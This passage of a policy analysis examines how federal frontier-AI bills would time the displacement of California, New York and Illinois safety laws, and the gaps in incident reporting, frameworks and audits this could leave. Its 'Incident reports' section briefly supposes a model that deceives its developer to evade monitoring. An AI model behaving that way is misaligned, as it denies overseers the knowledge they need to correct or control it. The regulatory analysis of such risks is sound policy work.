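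Neither wording protects against a loss of funding, because a standard remains in effect even when nobody enforces it. The federal government shut down for 43 days in autumn 2025, and a similar shutdown could leave nobody at CAISI to read incident reports. When the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered its staff to stop most of their work in February 2025, state consumer laws still applied because Congress had not displaced them. Under the June draft, state attorneys general who had opted in could still sue over federal violations, so some enforcement would continue without CAISI.

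### The three-year sunset in the June draft

The federal duties, the preemption clause and CAISI's legal basis would all expire three years after the June draft became law, unless Congress renewed them.

#### Whether SB 53 would revive

SB 53 would probably take effect again on that day without a new vote. Congress cannot repeal a state's statute, so SB 53 would stay in California's code throughout, and the bankruptcy cases suggest it would regain its force when the federal bar ended. The act's wording also supports this, since it gives way only "to the extent that" federal law preempts it.

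A developer could argue that the June draft goes further than the bankruptcy acts did. It forbids states to "continue in effect" any law it covers, so SB 53 might no longer be in effect when the ban expired. This reading is weak, because the ban would no longer apply by then. California could still remove the doubt by passing a short act that confirms the revival, as Louisiana did in 1843.

#### Duties that changed in the meantime

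| Duty | Likely position after March 1, 2030 |
|---|---|
| California's frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports | Resume, unless the state has repealed them |
| New York's and Illinois's 72-hour incident reports | Resume, replacing a 15-day federal deadline |
| Illinois's annual audit | Begins for the first time, with its 2028 start date already past |
| State amendments passed during the three years | Disputed |
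| Federal audits by licensed auditors | End |
| Federal whistleblower protection | Continues, but covers less |

The amendments are the hardest case. Under *Tua*, a law that a state passed while the federal bankruptcy act was in force would take effect when that act ended. But the act did not expressly forbid states to pass laws, whereas the June draft says that no state may "establish" one. A developer could argue that an amendment passed in 2029 was void from the start. California could reply that an amendment written to begin only after the sunset establishes nothing during the ban. If California lost that argument, it would be left with definitions from 2025 for a technology that had changed a great deal.

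Waiting until the sunset to update state law would also cause delay. Under California's default rule, an update passed in the summer of 2030 would start on January 1, 2031, 306 days after the federal duties ended. The legislature could avoid this with an urgency statute, but that needs a two-thirds vote in each house. Congress could solve the problem for every state by expressly allowing states, during the three years, to pass laws that take effect afterwards.

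Illinois's audit requirement was to begin on January 1, 2028, when federal law would have displaced it, so a court would have to decide whether developers owed an audit at once or had until the end of 2030. The auditors' licences from CAISI would have lapsed, although the auditors would still have their experience.

The whistleblower section does not expire, but it protects people who report violations of federal law on AI, and after 2030 developers would have no federal duty to publish a framework or report an incident. An employee who revealed that a developer had hidden the theft of its model weights would then depend mainly on state law, and New York's act has no whistleblower protection.

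#### Late or partial renewal

Congress often renews expiring laws late. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress restored it 43 days later. If the AI law lapsed in the same way, three state laws would come back into force for six weeks. To be safe, companies would have to follow both federal and state deadlines.

Renewing only part of the law would be more dangerous than letting all of it lapse. The preemption clause and the sections on framework, reporting and audit duties each have their own sunset, so Congress could extend preemption and let the duties expire. The companies would have good reason to ask for this, and opponents would have to stop it in a must-pass budget bill. Congress could remove this risk by adding one sentence that makes preemption last only as long as the federal duties.

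### Gaps that courts make

Courts can also open a gap before Congress passes any frontier AI law, because blocking a state law does not create a federal duty to replace it. California's AB 2655 required large online platforms to block or label deceptive AI-generated election content. In August 2025 a federal judge held in *Kohls v. Bonta* that Section 230 preempted it. Section 230, a 1996 law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post but does not require them to act against election fakes. The same month, the judge struck down a related law on election deepfakes on First Amendment grounds.

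Companies have also sued over laws on AI developers. At the end of December 2025, xAI challenged AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, arguing among other things that it forced the company to give up trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, so it stayed in force.

A lawsuit can delay a legal duty even if no judge rules on the case. In April 2026 xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department, which the December 2025 order had directed to challenge state AI laws, joined the case. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and in May the legislature replaced it with the narrower SB 189. The 2024 law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, and SB 189 takes effect 185 days later, on January 1, 2027. The state had already postponed the 2024 law once, and businesses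 had long lobbied to weaken it, so the lawsuit was not the only cause of the delay.

The frontier laws would probably face a First Amendment challenge, because they make companies publish statements about risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. SB 53 is easier to defend, since it requires technical facts about products and the reports to the state are confidential. Developers could bring the same First Amendment challenge against a federal framework duty. Courts usually strike down only the invalid part of a statute, so the federal duty could fall while the preemption clause stayed in force.

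Who brings the lawsuit affects how wide the gap is. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges generally cannot block enforcement against people who are not part of a case. If one developer won against SB 53, the others would still have to report. If the Justice Department won, a court would be more likely to block enforcement against all developers, since a narrower order would not give the federal government the relief it sought.

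If an appeals court reversed the ruling, the state could enforce its law again without re-enacting it. Courts have not settled whether the state could also penalise violations committed while the order was in force, and justices disagreed about this in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982). A cautious developer would therefore keep records of its incidents during the case, even if it stopped sending reports.

Congress can close this kind of gap quickly. In April 1890 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not ban sales of imported liquor still in its original packaging, which created a gap in Kansas's prohibition law. Congress gave the power back to the states 102 days later, on August 8. The next day Kansas arrested liquor seller Charles Rahrer, who argued that the state had to pass its ban again first. The Court disagreed in *In re Rahrer* (1891) and relied on that decision a year later in *Butler*.

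### Insurance after 1944

Insurance went through a handover in the other direction. The Supreme Court had held in 1869 that insurance was not interstate commerce, so the states had regulated it almost alone. In *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944), a price-fixing case against nearly 200 fire insurance companies, the Court reversed that position. Federal antitrust law now applied to an industry in which companies routinely set rates together, and state officials feared that their regulations and taxes on insurers would be open to challenge.

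Congress responded with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which President Roosevelt signed on March 9, 1945. The act confirmed that states could regulate and tax insurance, and that Congress's silence did not bar them from doing so. It also suspended the main federal antitrust laws for insurers until January 1, 1948, which Congress later extended to June 30, 1948. After that, those laws would apply only to the extent that state law did not regulate the business.

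States therefore knew the deadline and had a strong reason to meet it, because federal antitrust law would apply to any area they left unregulated. State insurance commissioners and the industry wrote model laws on rates, and by the early 1950s every state had such a law.

During the transition, which lasted more than three years, insurers in a state without rate regulation could fix prices with little risk of action by either government, although the federal ban on boycotts and coercion still applied. The test for state regulation was also easy to pass. In *FTC v. National Casualty* (1958), the Federal Trade Commission argued that it could still police misleading insurance advertising in states that banned it but did little to enforce the ban. The Supreme Court held that the state laws were enough to bar the commission from doing so.

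The June draft would also set a date, three years ahead, for responsibility to return to the states. But insurance regulators could pass laws during the waiting period, while a state that tried to prepare for the end of the AI act might violate it.

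## How the 2026 federal bills would time the handover

The FRONTIER Act has the fullest set of dates of the 2026 federal proposals on frontier AI. If it ended the state laws on enactment, as its sponsors seem to intend, developers would not have to file ordinary incident reports until six months after enactment or keep a safety framework until a year after.

The dates below assume that the president signs the bill on March 1, 2027, which would require its sponsors to reintroduce it in the new Congress first. They also assume that section 9, the preemption clause, displaces the California, New York and Illinois laws. If courts adopted the narrow reading of "new" in that section, those laws would stay in force, and most of the gaps would become overlaps.

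### The FRONTIER Act, duty by duty

Neither section 9 nor the bill as a whole has a start date. A federal statute without one takes effect when the president signs it, so the state duties would end on March 1, 2027. The federal duties in the U.S. House bill would start on several dates.

| Duty | State duty ends | Federal duty starts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with each new model | March 1, 2027 | March 1, 2027 | None |
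| 24-hour alert about an imminent danger to life | March 1, 2027 | March 1, 2027 | None |
| Critical safety incident report | March 1, 2027 | August 28, 2027 | 180 days |
| Quarterly summary of risks from internal use | March 1, 2027 | August 28, 2027 | 180 days |
| Published safety framework | March 1, 2027 | March 1, 2028 | 366 days |
| Disclosure statement (New York and Illinois) | March 1, 2027 | March 1, 2028 | 366 days |
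| Yearly compliance audit (Illinois) | Would have begun January 1, 2028 | March 1, 2028 | 60 days |
| Assessment by a licensed auditor | No state duty | One year after the first suitable auditor gets a license | No state duty to lose |
| Obeying federal emergency orders | No state duty | March 1, 2027 | No state duty to lose |

Transparency reports would have no gap because the bill lists their contents and no agency has to act first. The bill would also strengthen the duty by allowing penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation against any frontier developer, including the smaller ones that the states cannot fine. A developer that published its report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

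#### Incident reports

Developers would have to send incident reports through a confidential channel. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create, would have 180 days to set it up.

Suppose a developer discovers on April 1, 2027, that a model has deceived it to evade monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. All three states would have required a report, but their laws ended a month earlier, and the federal reporting channel may not open until August. The 24-hour alert goes to law enforcement, so it doesn't depend on that channel, but it covers only incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. When the channel opens, the developer could argue that it never had to report the incident, because the 72-hour deadline passed while there was nowhere to file.

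#### Frameworks

For a year, no law would require a large developer to follow its published framework. The transparency report would partly fill this gap, because it must cover each catastrophic risk assessment that the developer carried out under its framework, and knowingly false statements are illegal. A company that released a new model in 2027 would therefore have to disclose these assessments, although it could argue that no framework counts for this purpose until 2028.

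Transparency reports would not cover models that a company uses only internally, since a company publishes a report only when it makes a model available to others. Between March and August 2027, no federal or state frontier law would require a developer to tell anyone about the risks of such a model, unless an incident put lives in immediate danger.

#### Audits

The first of the bill's two outside checks is a yearly audit of whether a large developer follows its own framework, on terms close to those in Illinois. The auditor does not need a license, so this audit can begin on a fixed date. The 60-day gap depends on when the president signs the bill. Signing by January 1, 2027 would start the federal audit no later than the Illinois one, and each day of delay after that in 2027 would add a day to the gap.

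The second check goes further because the auditor must judge whether the framework is good enough. It applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. They would have to hire a licensed auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization (IVO), within a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with capacity to take them on. If the Under Secretary issued that license six months after the licensing rules, the duty would begin on February 28, 2029. No state requires such an assessment, so this delay would not create a regulatory gap.

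#### Emergency orders

From the first day, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable if the Secretary made a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

This power would make the first six months safer than the table suggests, but the Secretary could act only on dangers that someone had reported or officials had found. The bill requires licensed auditors to refer imminent catastrophic risks to the Secretary within 72 hours, but none would be licensed yet. Emergency orders would also become the government's only way to restrict a model on these grounds. Officials could no longer use export controls for this purpose, as they did against Anthropic in June, unless Congress expressly allowed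 it.

#### Companies and workers outside the federal duties

Some companies would lose their state duties and never get federal ones. The states' test for a large developer is $500 million in yearly revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer needs only $50 million in revenue over 36 months but must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that time. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that spent $900 million on AI over three years would have to publish a framework in California now, but would never have to under the federal law.

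The bill also omits the whistleblower protections in the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls them the draft's best-designed provision and says that without them, any employee could be fired for reporting an incident through the new federal channel. That is probably too pessimistic for California and Illinois, whose bans on retaliation should survive because retaliation is not among section 9's three subjects.

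### If the federal office is two years late

The office that would run all this does not exist. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, the bill never mentions CAISI, creates the Under Secretary's post only in a definition, and omits the $100 million a year and special hiring powers that the June draft would have given CAISI. The essay expresses doubt that a new office would be an improvement, even though CAISI has recently lost Chris Fall and Paul Christiano.

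The bill's fees would cover only the cost of registering large developers, and they would begin a year after enactment. The Under Secretary would have to open the incident channel and finish three sets of rules within six months of enactment. The money for that work would have to come from the Commerce Department's existing budget or a new appropriation.

Agencies often miss such deadlines by years. For example, the Under Secretary might finish both the rules and the reporting channels on August 28, 2029, two years late.

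| Duty | What it waits for | Federal duty starts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Nothing | March 1, 2027 | None |
| Critical safety incident report | Reporting channel | August 28, 2029 | 911 days |
| Quarterly summary of internal risks | Reporting channel | August 28, 2029 | 911 days |
| Published safety framework | Nothing | March 1, 2028 | 366 days |
| Yearly compliance audit | Nothing | March 1, 2028 | 60 days |
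| Disclosure statement | A form and a fee | March 1, 2028, on paper | At least 366 days |
| Assessment by a licensed auditor | Licensing rules, then a license | February 28, 2031 | No state duty to lose |

Frameworks and compliance audits would start on time because the statute itself sets out what companies must do, but they would be weaker. One of the late rules would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Without it, a developer could publish a framework as general as those critics already complain about in California, and the auditor would only check whether the company had followed a document that required little.

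From March 1, 2028, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement in the form the Under Secretary prescribes and paid a fee. If there were no form by then, a literal reading would make every large developer's frontier models illegal to operate. A court would probably not enforce this, and the Under Secretary could avoid the problem by accepting a letter. Still, the risk would give companies a reason to press for at least the form to be finished on time.

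A delay would harm incident reporting most, but that duty is also the easiest to start on time. The reporting channel needs no formal rule, and a basic version would need only a secure inbox and staff to read it. If the channel opened on schedule and only the rules were late, incident reports would still start after 180 days. The late rules would mainly delay the licensed assessments and leave the frameworks weaker.

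A delay would do more damage in one respect under the FRONTIER Act than under the June draft, because the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. The June draft would expire after three years, so the states could get their powers back.

### How states could enforce the federal duties

The FRONTIER Act would let any state's attorney general enforce the federal duties, including in states that have never passed a frontier AI law. The process would work like this:

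1. The attorney general opts in, under procedures that the Under Secretary sets.
2. The state then receives the incident reports, the quarterly summaries and redacted copies of the compliance audits. A second opt-in covers the licensed auditors' reports and any violations that those auditors refer for enforcement.
3. Before suing, the attorney general sends the complaint to the US Attorney General and notifies the Under Secretary as well if the case concerns transparency or reporting. A state that cannot do this in advance can do it on the day it sues.
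4. The state can seek up to $1 million for each day of a violation and a court order making the company comply.
5. The US Attorney General can join the case or bring a separate one.

The bill would let states collect the federal penalty for a missing disclosure statement without showing that the violation harmed their residents. That penalty is $10,000 a day, ten times the penalty in New York and Illinois. If a state thinks a company has redacted too much of a licensed auditor's report, it could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide.

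The federal government could block a state's case. If the Justice Department sues first, no state may sue the same company over the same violation until that case ends. If a state sues first and the department follows, the state's case stops and resumes only if the court dismisses the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could bring a narrow case, settle it for little and ask the court to enter the settlement as a final judgment. That might end the state's case too.

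States would have no role in enforcing emergency orders. Only the US Attorney General could do that, in the federal trial court in Washington.

The larger problem is that the bill leaves unclear when this would begin. States opt in "pursuant to" the Under Secretary's regulations, but the bill permits rather than requires the Under Secretary to write them, and it sets no deadline. If the Under Secretary never issued them, a developer could argue that no state had validly opted in. A state could reply that Congress gave it the right to opt in and left only the procedures to the Under Secretary. The wording seems to favor the developer, since the opt-in clauses refer to the regulations first.

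Until the regulations existed, the Justice Department might be the only enforcer. California could not enforce its own transparency law and might be unable to enforce the federal one. The tables show no gap for the transparency report because someone could enforce it from the first day, but enforcement would depend on whether the department chose to act.

### The other federal proposals

The other proposals are less complete, and only the June draft has dates that can be compared with the FRONTIER Act's.

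| Proposal | Latest status | What happens to state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Never introduced in this form; the FRONTIER Act grew out of it | End on enactment, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | In two House committees since July 23 | End on enactment, if the sponsors' reading is right |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Talks had stalled by September 29 | Federal law displaces state AI laws |
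| Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act | Summary released November 19, bill text to follow | Stronger state laws reportedly survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline released November 19, bill text to follow | States can go further than the federal law |

The U.S. House of Representatives sent the FRONTIER Act to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee, and had recorded no further action by early September. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

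#### The June draft

The preemption clause in the June draft, section 121, has no delayed effective date either. If the president signed the draft on March 1, 2027, the gaps for incident reports and frameworks would be about as long as under the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is the licensed audits.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for incident reports | August 28, 2027 | August 28, 2027 |
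| Time allowed for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Safety framework | March 1, 2028 | March 1, 2028 |
| Rules for licensing auditors | No deadline | August 28, 2027 |
| Licensed audits begin | March 1, 2028 | One year after the first suitable license |
| Audits by unlicensed firms | None | March 1, 2028 |
| Federal whistleblower protection | March 1, 2027 | None |
| Preemption expires | March 1, 2030 | Never |

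Under the June draft, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year. But CAISI could not license anyone until it had written the rules, which it would have no deadline to do. If the rules were not ready by March 2028, developers would have a duty they could not perform, and a court would be unlikely to fine them for it.

The FRONTIER Act fixes this by starting the clock at the first license. It also adds a compliance audit that needs no license, so companies would face at least one kind of audit even if licensing failed. The compliance audit matters more for the handover because it replaces the Illinois audit.

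The June draft's three-year expiry makes delay much worse. If CAISI took until August 28, 2029 to finish the licensing rules, only 185 days would remain before the audit requirement lapsed. Auditors would still have to apply for licenses and developers would have to hire them, so the first audits might never happen. Throughout the three years, states would have been unable to require their own audits.

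Even with no delays, Section 121 would preempt state law for 1,096 days, but the federal framework duty that justifies preemption would be in force for only 730 of them. State law would be preempted for a third of that time with no federal framework duty in its place.

CAISI would also have little time to prepare for incident reports. The draft gives the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish the center in law, then three months to appoint a director. If the Secretary used all of that time, the director would start on July 30, 2027, which is 29 days before the incident channel would be due. The existing staff could start preparing the channel earlier, but the draft assigns that work to the director.

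The draft's whistleblower section would take effect on enactment, but it covers only violations of federal law, and most federal duties would not start in the first year. An employee who revealed in April 2027 that a company was ignoring its published framework might therefore have no federal protection.

Since June, the FRONTIER Act's deadlines for incidents and licensing rules have tightened, but the dates for frameworks and for the end of state laws have not changed. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy praised the bill for having "clocks tightened" in a statement released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

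#### The Senate negotiators' draft

In September, a bipartisan group of senators was negotiating a stricter bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

The bill's effect on the handover would depend on dates that the negotiators could still change. A duty of care (a general duty to take reasonable precautions) can bind companies as soon as a law takes effect, without an agency rule, and a power to block models could also begin then. If both began immediately, the federal government would start with stronger legal powers than the states have now.

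The bill could still leave a gap in information, because a duty of care requires a company to be careful but not necessarily to report incidents. If the bill overrode state reporting duties and left federal reporting to a later rule, officials would have the power to block a dangerous model but no reliable way of learning about it.

Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described disputes over how far the bill should go but still considered it the most likely way for Congress to act that year. Within a week, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for passing anything before the midterms "essentially shut." Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before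 the election.

#### The November proposals

On November 19, two groups of House members proposed a different approach to state law. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act ahead of the full text, according to Targeted News Service. The revision would reportedly leave stronger state laws in effect.

On the same day, Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties and give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, quotes her calling the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling." Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their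 own safeguards.

A federal floor normally avoids the timing problem, because state laws continue whether or not the federal agency is ready. Whether these two bills would avoid it depends on how they define the state laws they preserve. If a bill had the FRONTIER Act's dates and preserved only state requirements "stronger" than the federal ones, then on a strict reading the incident-reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois would all end on March 1, 2027, and the 180-day gap would remain. California's 15-day deadline is weaker than the federal 72 hours, and the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois only match it.

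One could reasonably reply that any state duty is stronger than a federal duty that has not started, so California's 15-day deadline would apply until August and then be displaced. But a court could also compare the two texts without considering when they take effect, and the developer would ask it to. Congress could avoid the dispute by displacing only state laws that make it impossible to comply with the federal one. Reporting within 72 hours meets every deadline, so all three state duties would remain in force.

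The drawback is that companies would have to keep filing with three states as well as the federal government, possibly permanently. Obernolte wanted to end this patchwork, so some of the original sponsors might find the revised bill harder to accept.

### Positions on the timing

Most of the public argument is about whether federal law should displace state law, and much less of it is about when. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act defend preemption as a way to get one set of rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a national framework, and Ripon Advance quotes him saying that it will give developers "clear rules of the road." This is a good argument for a single federal law, but it does not explain why the state laws should end a year before the federal framework duty begins,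 leaving no rules of that kind in between.

The sponsors may expect developers to keep following the frameworks they have already published, since they will soon have to publish them again. That would not help with incident reports, which companies have reason to withhold.

The White House's December 2025 executive order showed that it was willing to end state laws without any federal replacement. But Bullock describes "a remarkable shift" in what officials have said and done about AI since Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and the June export controls fit that description. So it is hard to tell whether the president would now object to a bill that kept the state laws for a year or two.

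The three states' statutes let a federal standard take over only once it exists. Section 9 nearly reverses that order by ending the state duty first.

Safety groups mostly want federal law to set minimum standards. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and other organizations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards, independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards." Their letter doesn't propose a transition period, which would be unnecessary if the federal minimum preserved existing state laws.

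Bullock's position is closer to the sponsors'. He thinks the June draft is the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but that its preemption clause makes it harmful on balance. His main complaint was the range of subjects the clause covers, which the FRONTIER Act narrows. The clause's effective date is a separate problem, and Congress could fix it without reopening the negotiation over subjects.

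Companies' interests depend on which duties they already perform. OpenAI has endorsed the states' shared template, so it would presumably not find it very burdensome to keep reporting to the states until the federal channel opened. Other companies might find it so. Some industry groups opposed the June draft, as did labor and civil society groups for different reasons, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

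The largest developers already comply with California's law, so they have little financial stake in the gap itself. Their strongest commercial reason to end the state laws early is probably to avoid the Illinois audit, which would be a new expense in 2028. But the FRONTIER Act would require a similar audit 60 days later.

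## Which designs keep oversight continuous

Congress could choose among six main designs for the handover:

1. Enactment: state duties end when the president signs, and federal duties start later, as with Vermont's food labels.
2. Fixed date: state duties end on a later date that Congress picks, for example two years after enactment.
3. Duty by duty: each state duty ends when the matching federal duty becomes enforceable, much as in the vehicle safety act.
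4. Adequacy finding: state duties end when an agency finds the federal system good enough, or on a backstop date, for example four years after enactment.
5. Federal floor: state duties never end, and states can demand more than the federal law does.
6. Copied state text: Congress turns a state's provisions into federal law from the first day and ends the state versions. An agency can write its own rule later. The furniture fire standard is the nearest precedent.

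The table tests each design on incident reports, the duty companies have most reason to neglect. It assumes that the president signs on March 1, 2027, and that the agency's rule is due 180 days later. A design survives one of the first four failures if an official can still penalise a developer that hides an incident, and it survives the last if some government can still update the reporting duty before the agency's rule begins.

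| Design | Rule is two years late | Agency has no staff | Court strikes the rule down | Administration won't enforce | Risks outgrow the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment | Fails for 911 days | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless states can enforce the federal duty | Fails |
| Fixed date (two years) | Fails for 180 days | Survives for two years | Survives for two years | Survives for two years | Survives for two years |
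| Duty by duty | Survives | Depends on what counts as enforceable | Survives if state law resumes | Depends on whether states can enforce the federal duty | Survives |
| Adequacy finding (four-year backstop) | Survives | Survives until the backstop, if the finding covers staff | Survives if the finding lapses with the rule | Fails if the administration makes the finding anyway | Survives until the finding |
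| Federal floor | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Copied state text | Survives | Depends on whether states still receive reports | Survives if the copied text returns | Depends on whether states can enforce it | Fails, unless an agency can update the text |

### Why some designs fail

A late federal rule does harm only if state law ends whether or not the federal duty has started. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the FRONTIER Act has this problem because the market for licensed audits "will take years to set up." Ending state law on a fixed date works only if Congress guesses the delay correctly. If the date is set at two years, a rule that is two years late leaves a 180-day gap, while a rule that is on time leaves companies with both state and federal duties for 551 days.

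An agency without staff is harder to guard against. If state duties ended on the federal compliance date, a duty-by-duty clause could transfer the work to an agency with no one to do it. An adequacy finding deals with this best if Congress makes staff and systems part of the test, as it did for the board that oversees company auditors. A duty-by-duty clause can do something similar by treating a federal reporting duty as enforceable only once the reporting channel works.

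When a court strikes down a federal rule, state law resumes automatically only if federal preemption lasts no longer than the federal duty. Even then, state law can't fill the gap if the court's reasoning also applies to the states. For example, a ruling that the First Amendment forbids compulsory safety frameworks would probably invalidate California's requirement as well as the federal one.

Federal refusal to enforce is the most difficult failure to handle, because the federal rule stays on the books and nothing triggers the return of state law. Only a federal floor keeps oversight fully continuous in this case, because state attorneys general go on enforcing their own statutes. Other designs can come close by letting states enforce the federal duty. An adequacy finding could make matters worse, because an administration that wanted less oversight could make the finding early and then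 do nothing.

The last column covers laws that states have not yet passed. Bullock considers these more important than the existing three, which he describes as a foundation for later efforts. He expects the risks to become harder to deny, and states to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. Copying state text does badly by this measure because it turns California's 2025 definitions, or Illinois's 2026 ones, into national law and stops the states from improving them.

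If continuity were the only aim, Congress would choose the federal floor. Its main weakness is that it relies on a few states to keep and enforce their laws. It is also the design that the White House and much of the industry most want to avoid, and some of their reasons are good.

### What continuity costs

#### Duplicate and conflicting duties

From 2027, a large developer on the default schedule must send each of the three states four summaries of internal risks a year, or 12 in total. A permanent federal floor with the same duty would raise the total to 16, while a single national rule would require four. This is a minor expense for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

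Contradictory duties would cost much more. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, warns that they could force companies to build separate products for different states or stop operating in some. Disclosure laws seldom contradict each other, since a company can write one report that meets the strictest deadline. But a floor would also let states go beyond disclosure. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that New York's bill, as it stood in 2025, would have barred the release of models that posed "unreasonable" risks of deadly or costly incidents. If several states adopted such a rule and interpreted it differently, a developer could not comply with all of them just by writing a report.

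#### Fifty regimes

The case against fifty state regimes is strongest for frontier models. A developer sells the same model in every state, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for the whole country, even though people elsewhere did not elect its legislators. The White House adds that start-ups can least afford to track many sets of rules.

So far, three regimes share one template. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. That could change. According to King, more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing preemption in the June draft, so many states evidently want to keep the option of passing their own laws.

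Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that car manufacturers, a useful comparison for AI companies, learned to live with two emissions standards, California's and the federal one, but not more. They also warn that a national regulator can slow an industry down, a complaint critics make about the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Uniform rules may therefore be stricter than the companies asking for them expect.

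#### Early rules that favor large companies

An essay in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, argues that early regulation can entrench the companies best able to comply with it, which then have less reason to pursue disruptive technology. This is a weak objection to keeping the three state laws for another year or two, since their heaviest duties apply only to large developers. It is a stronger objection to letting states write stricter laws indefinitely. It also applies to a mistaken federal rule, which would affect every state at once and leave no alternative for comparison.

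#### Uncertain dates and an agency that never acts

If state duties last until a federal duty starts, companies can't be sure when the state duties will end. An adequacy finding adds to the uncertainty, because opponents can challenge it. The privacy group EPIC, for example, has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Frontier developers should be able to tolerate this uncertainty, because they would know their duties, which mostly match what they already do, and would be unsure only about when those duties end.

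An agency might also never act, leaving companies with new federal duties and all the old state ones. A backstop date would protect them, but if the state laws ended on that date with nothing to replace them, the gap would reopen. A safer backstop would turn the state text into federal law on that date.

If state law ended only when the federal duty took effect, companies would also have a reason to press the agency to act, because they would have to keep making state filings until it did. The cost of those filings would probably be a concrete enough injury to let them sue over the delay.

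#### Frozen state rules

Keeping existing state laws in force costs companies much less than letting states pass new ones. Congress could keep the existing laws and block new ones, and King describes section 9 of the FRONTIER Act in roughly this way, as displacing "new state rules" on its three subjects. If courts agreed, states could not respond to new risks, and companies would have to file both state and federal reports indefinitely.

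As a compromise, Congress could bar states from adding duties on a subject only until the federal deadline for that subject, as it did for chemicals under review. A California bill passed in the summer of 2027 would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, two months before the federal framework duty, so a freeze would do the public little harm if federal officials were on time, except in an emergency. States would be free to act if federal officials missed the deadline.

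### The published proposals

#### Bullock's issue-by-issue approach

Bullock (2025) argues in *AI Federalism* that Congress cannot settle the division of power over a new technology in one statute, because nobody can predict which risks will matter. Dividing authority over electricity took decades. Cities and towns regulated it first, states began to take over in 1907, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal agency authority over wholesale sales between states. For AI, he wants Congress to displace fairly narrow categories of state law after deciding on federal policy for each.

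He also gives a political reason to settle the federal policy first. If Congress removes the state laws and promises a federal framework later, it will be under much less pressure to reach a deal.

Bullock suggests keeping each period of preemption short, perhaps two years. He thinks even the three-year period proposed by Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, may be too long. Ball's proposal would create a federal transparency regime and displace state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. Because the federal duties would not cover most of those subjects, the proposal would create gaps even if every deadline were met.

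Bullock's gradual approach can itself produce long regulatory gaps, as the electricity example shows. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that Rhode Island could not set the price of power that a local company sold to a utility in Massachusetts, and no federal agency could set it either until 1935.

To avoid a gap in oversight, the two-year period should also start when the federal duty becomes enforceable. If it started at enactment and the federal duties followed the FRONTIER Act's dates, state framework laws would be out of force for both years, but the federal framework duty would be in force only in the second. If that duty depended on a slow rulemaking, it might never begin.

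Bullock acknowledges that this approach would let some harmful state laws take effect, but he thinks they would strengthen the case for displacing them. He also accepts that passing a series of narrow bills is harder in today's Congress than in the twentieth century. Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law, so it may not be able to pass several.

#### One-to-one preemption

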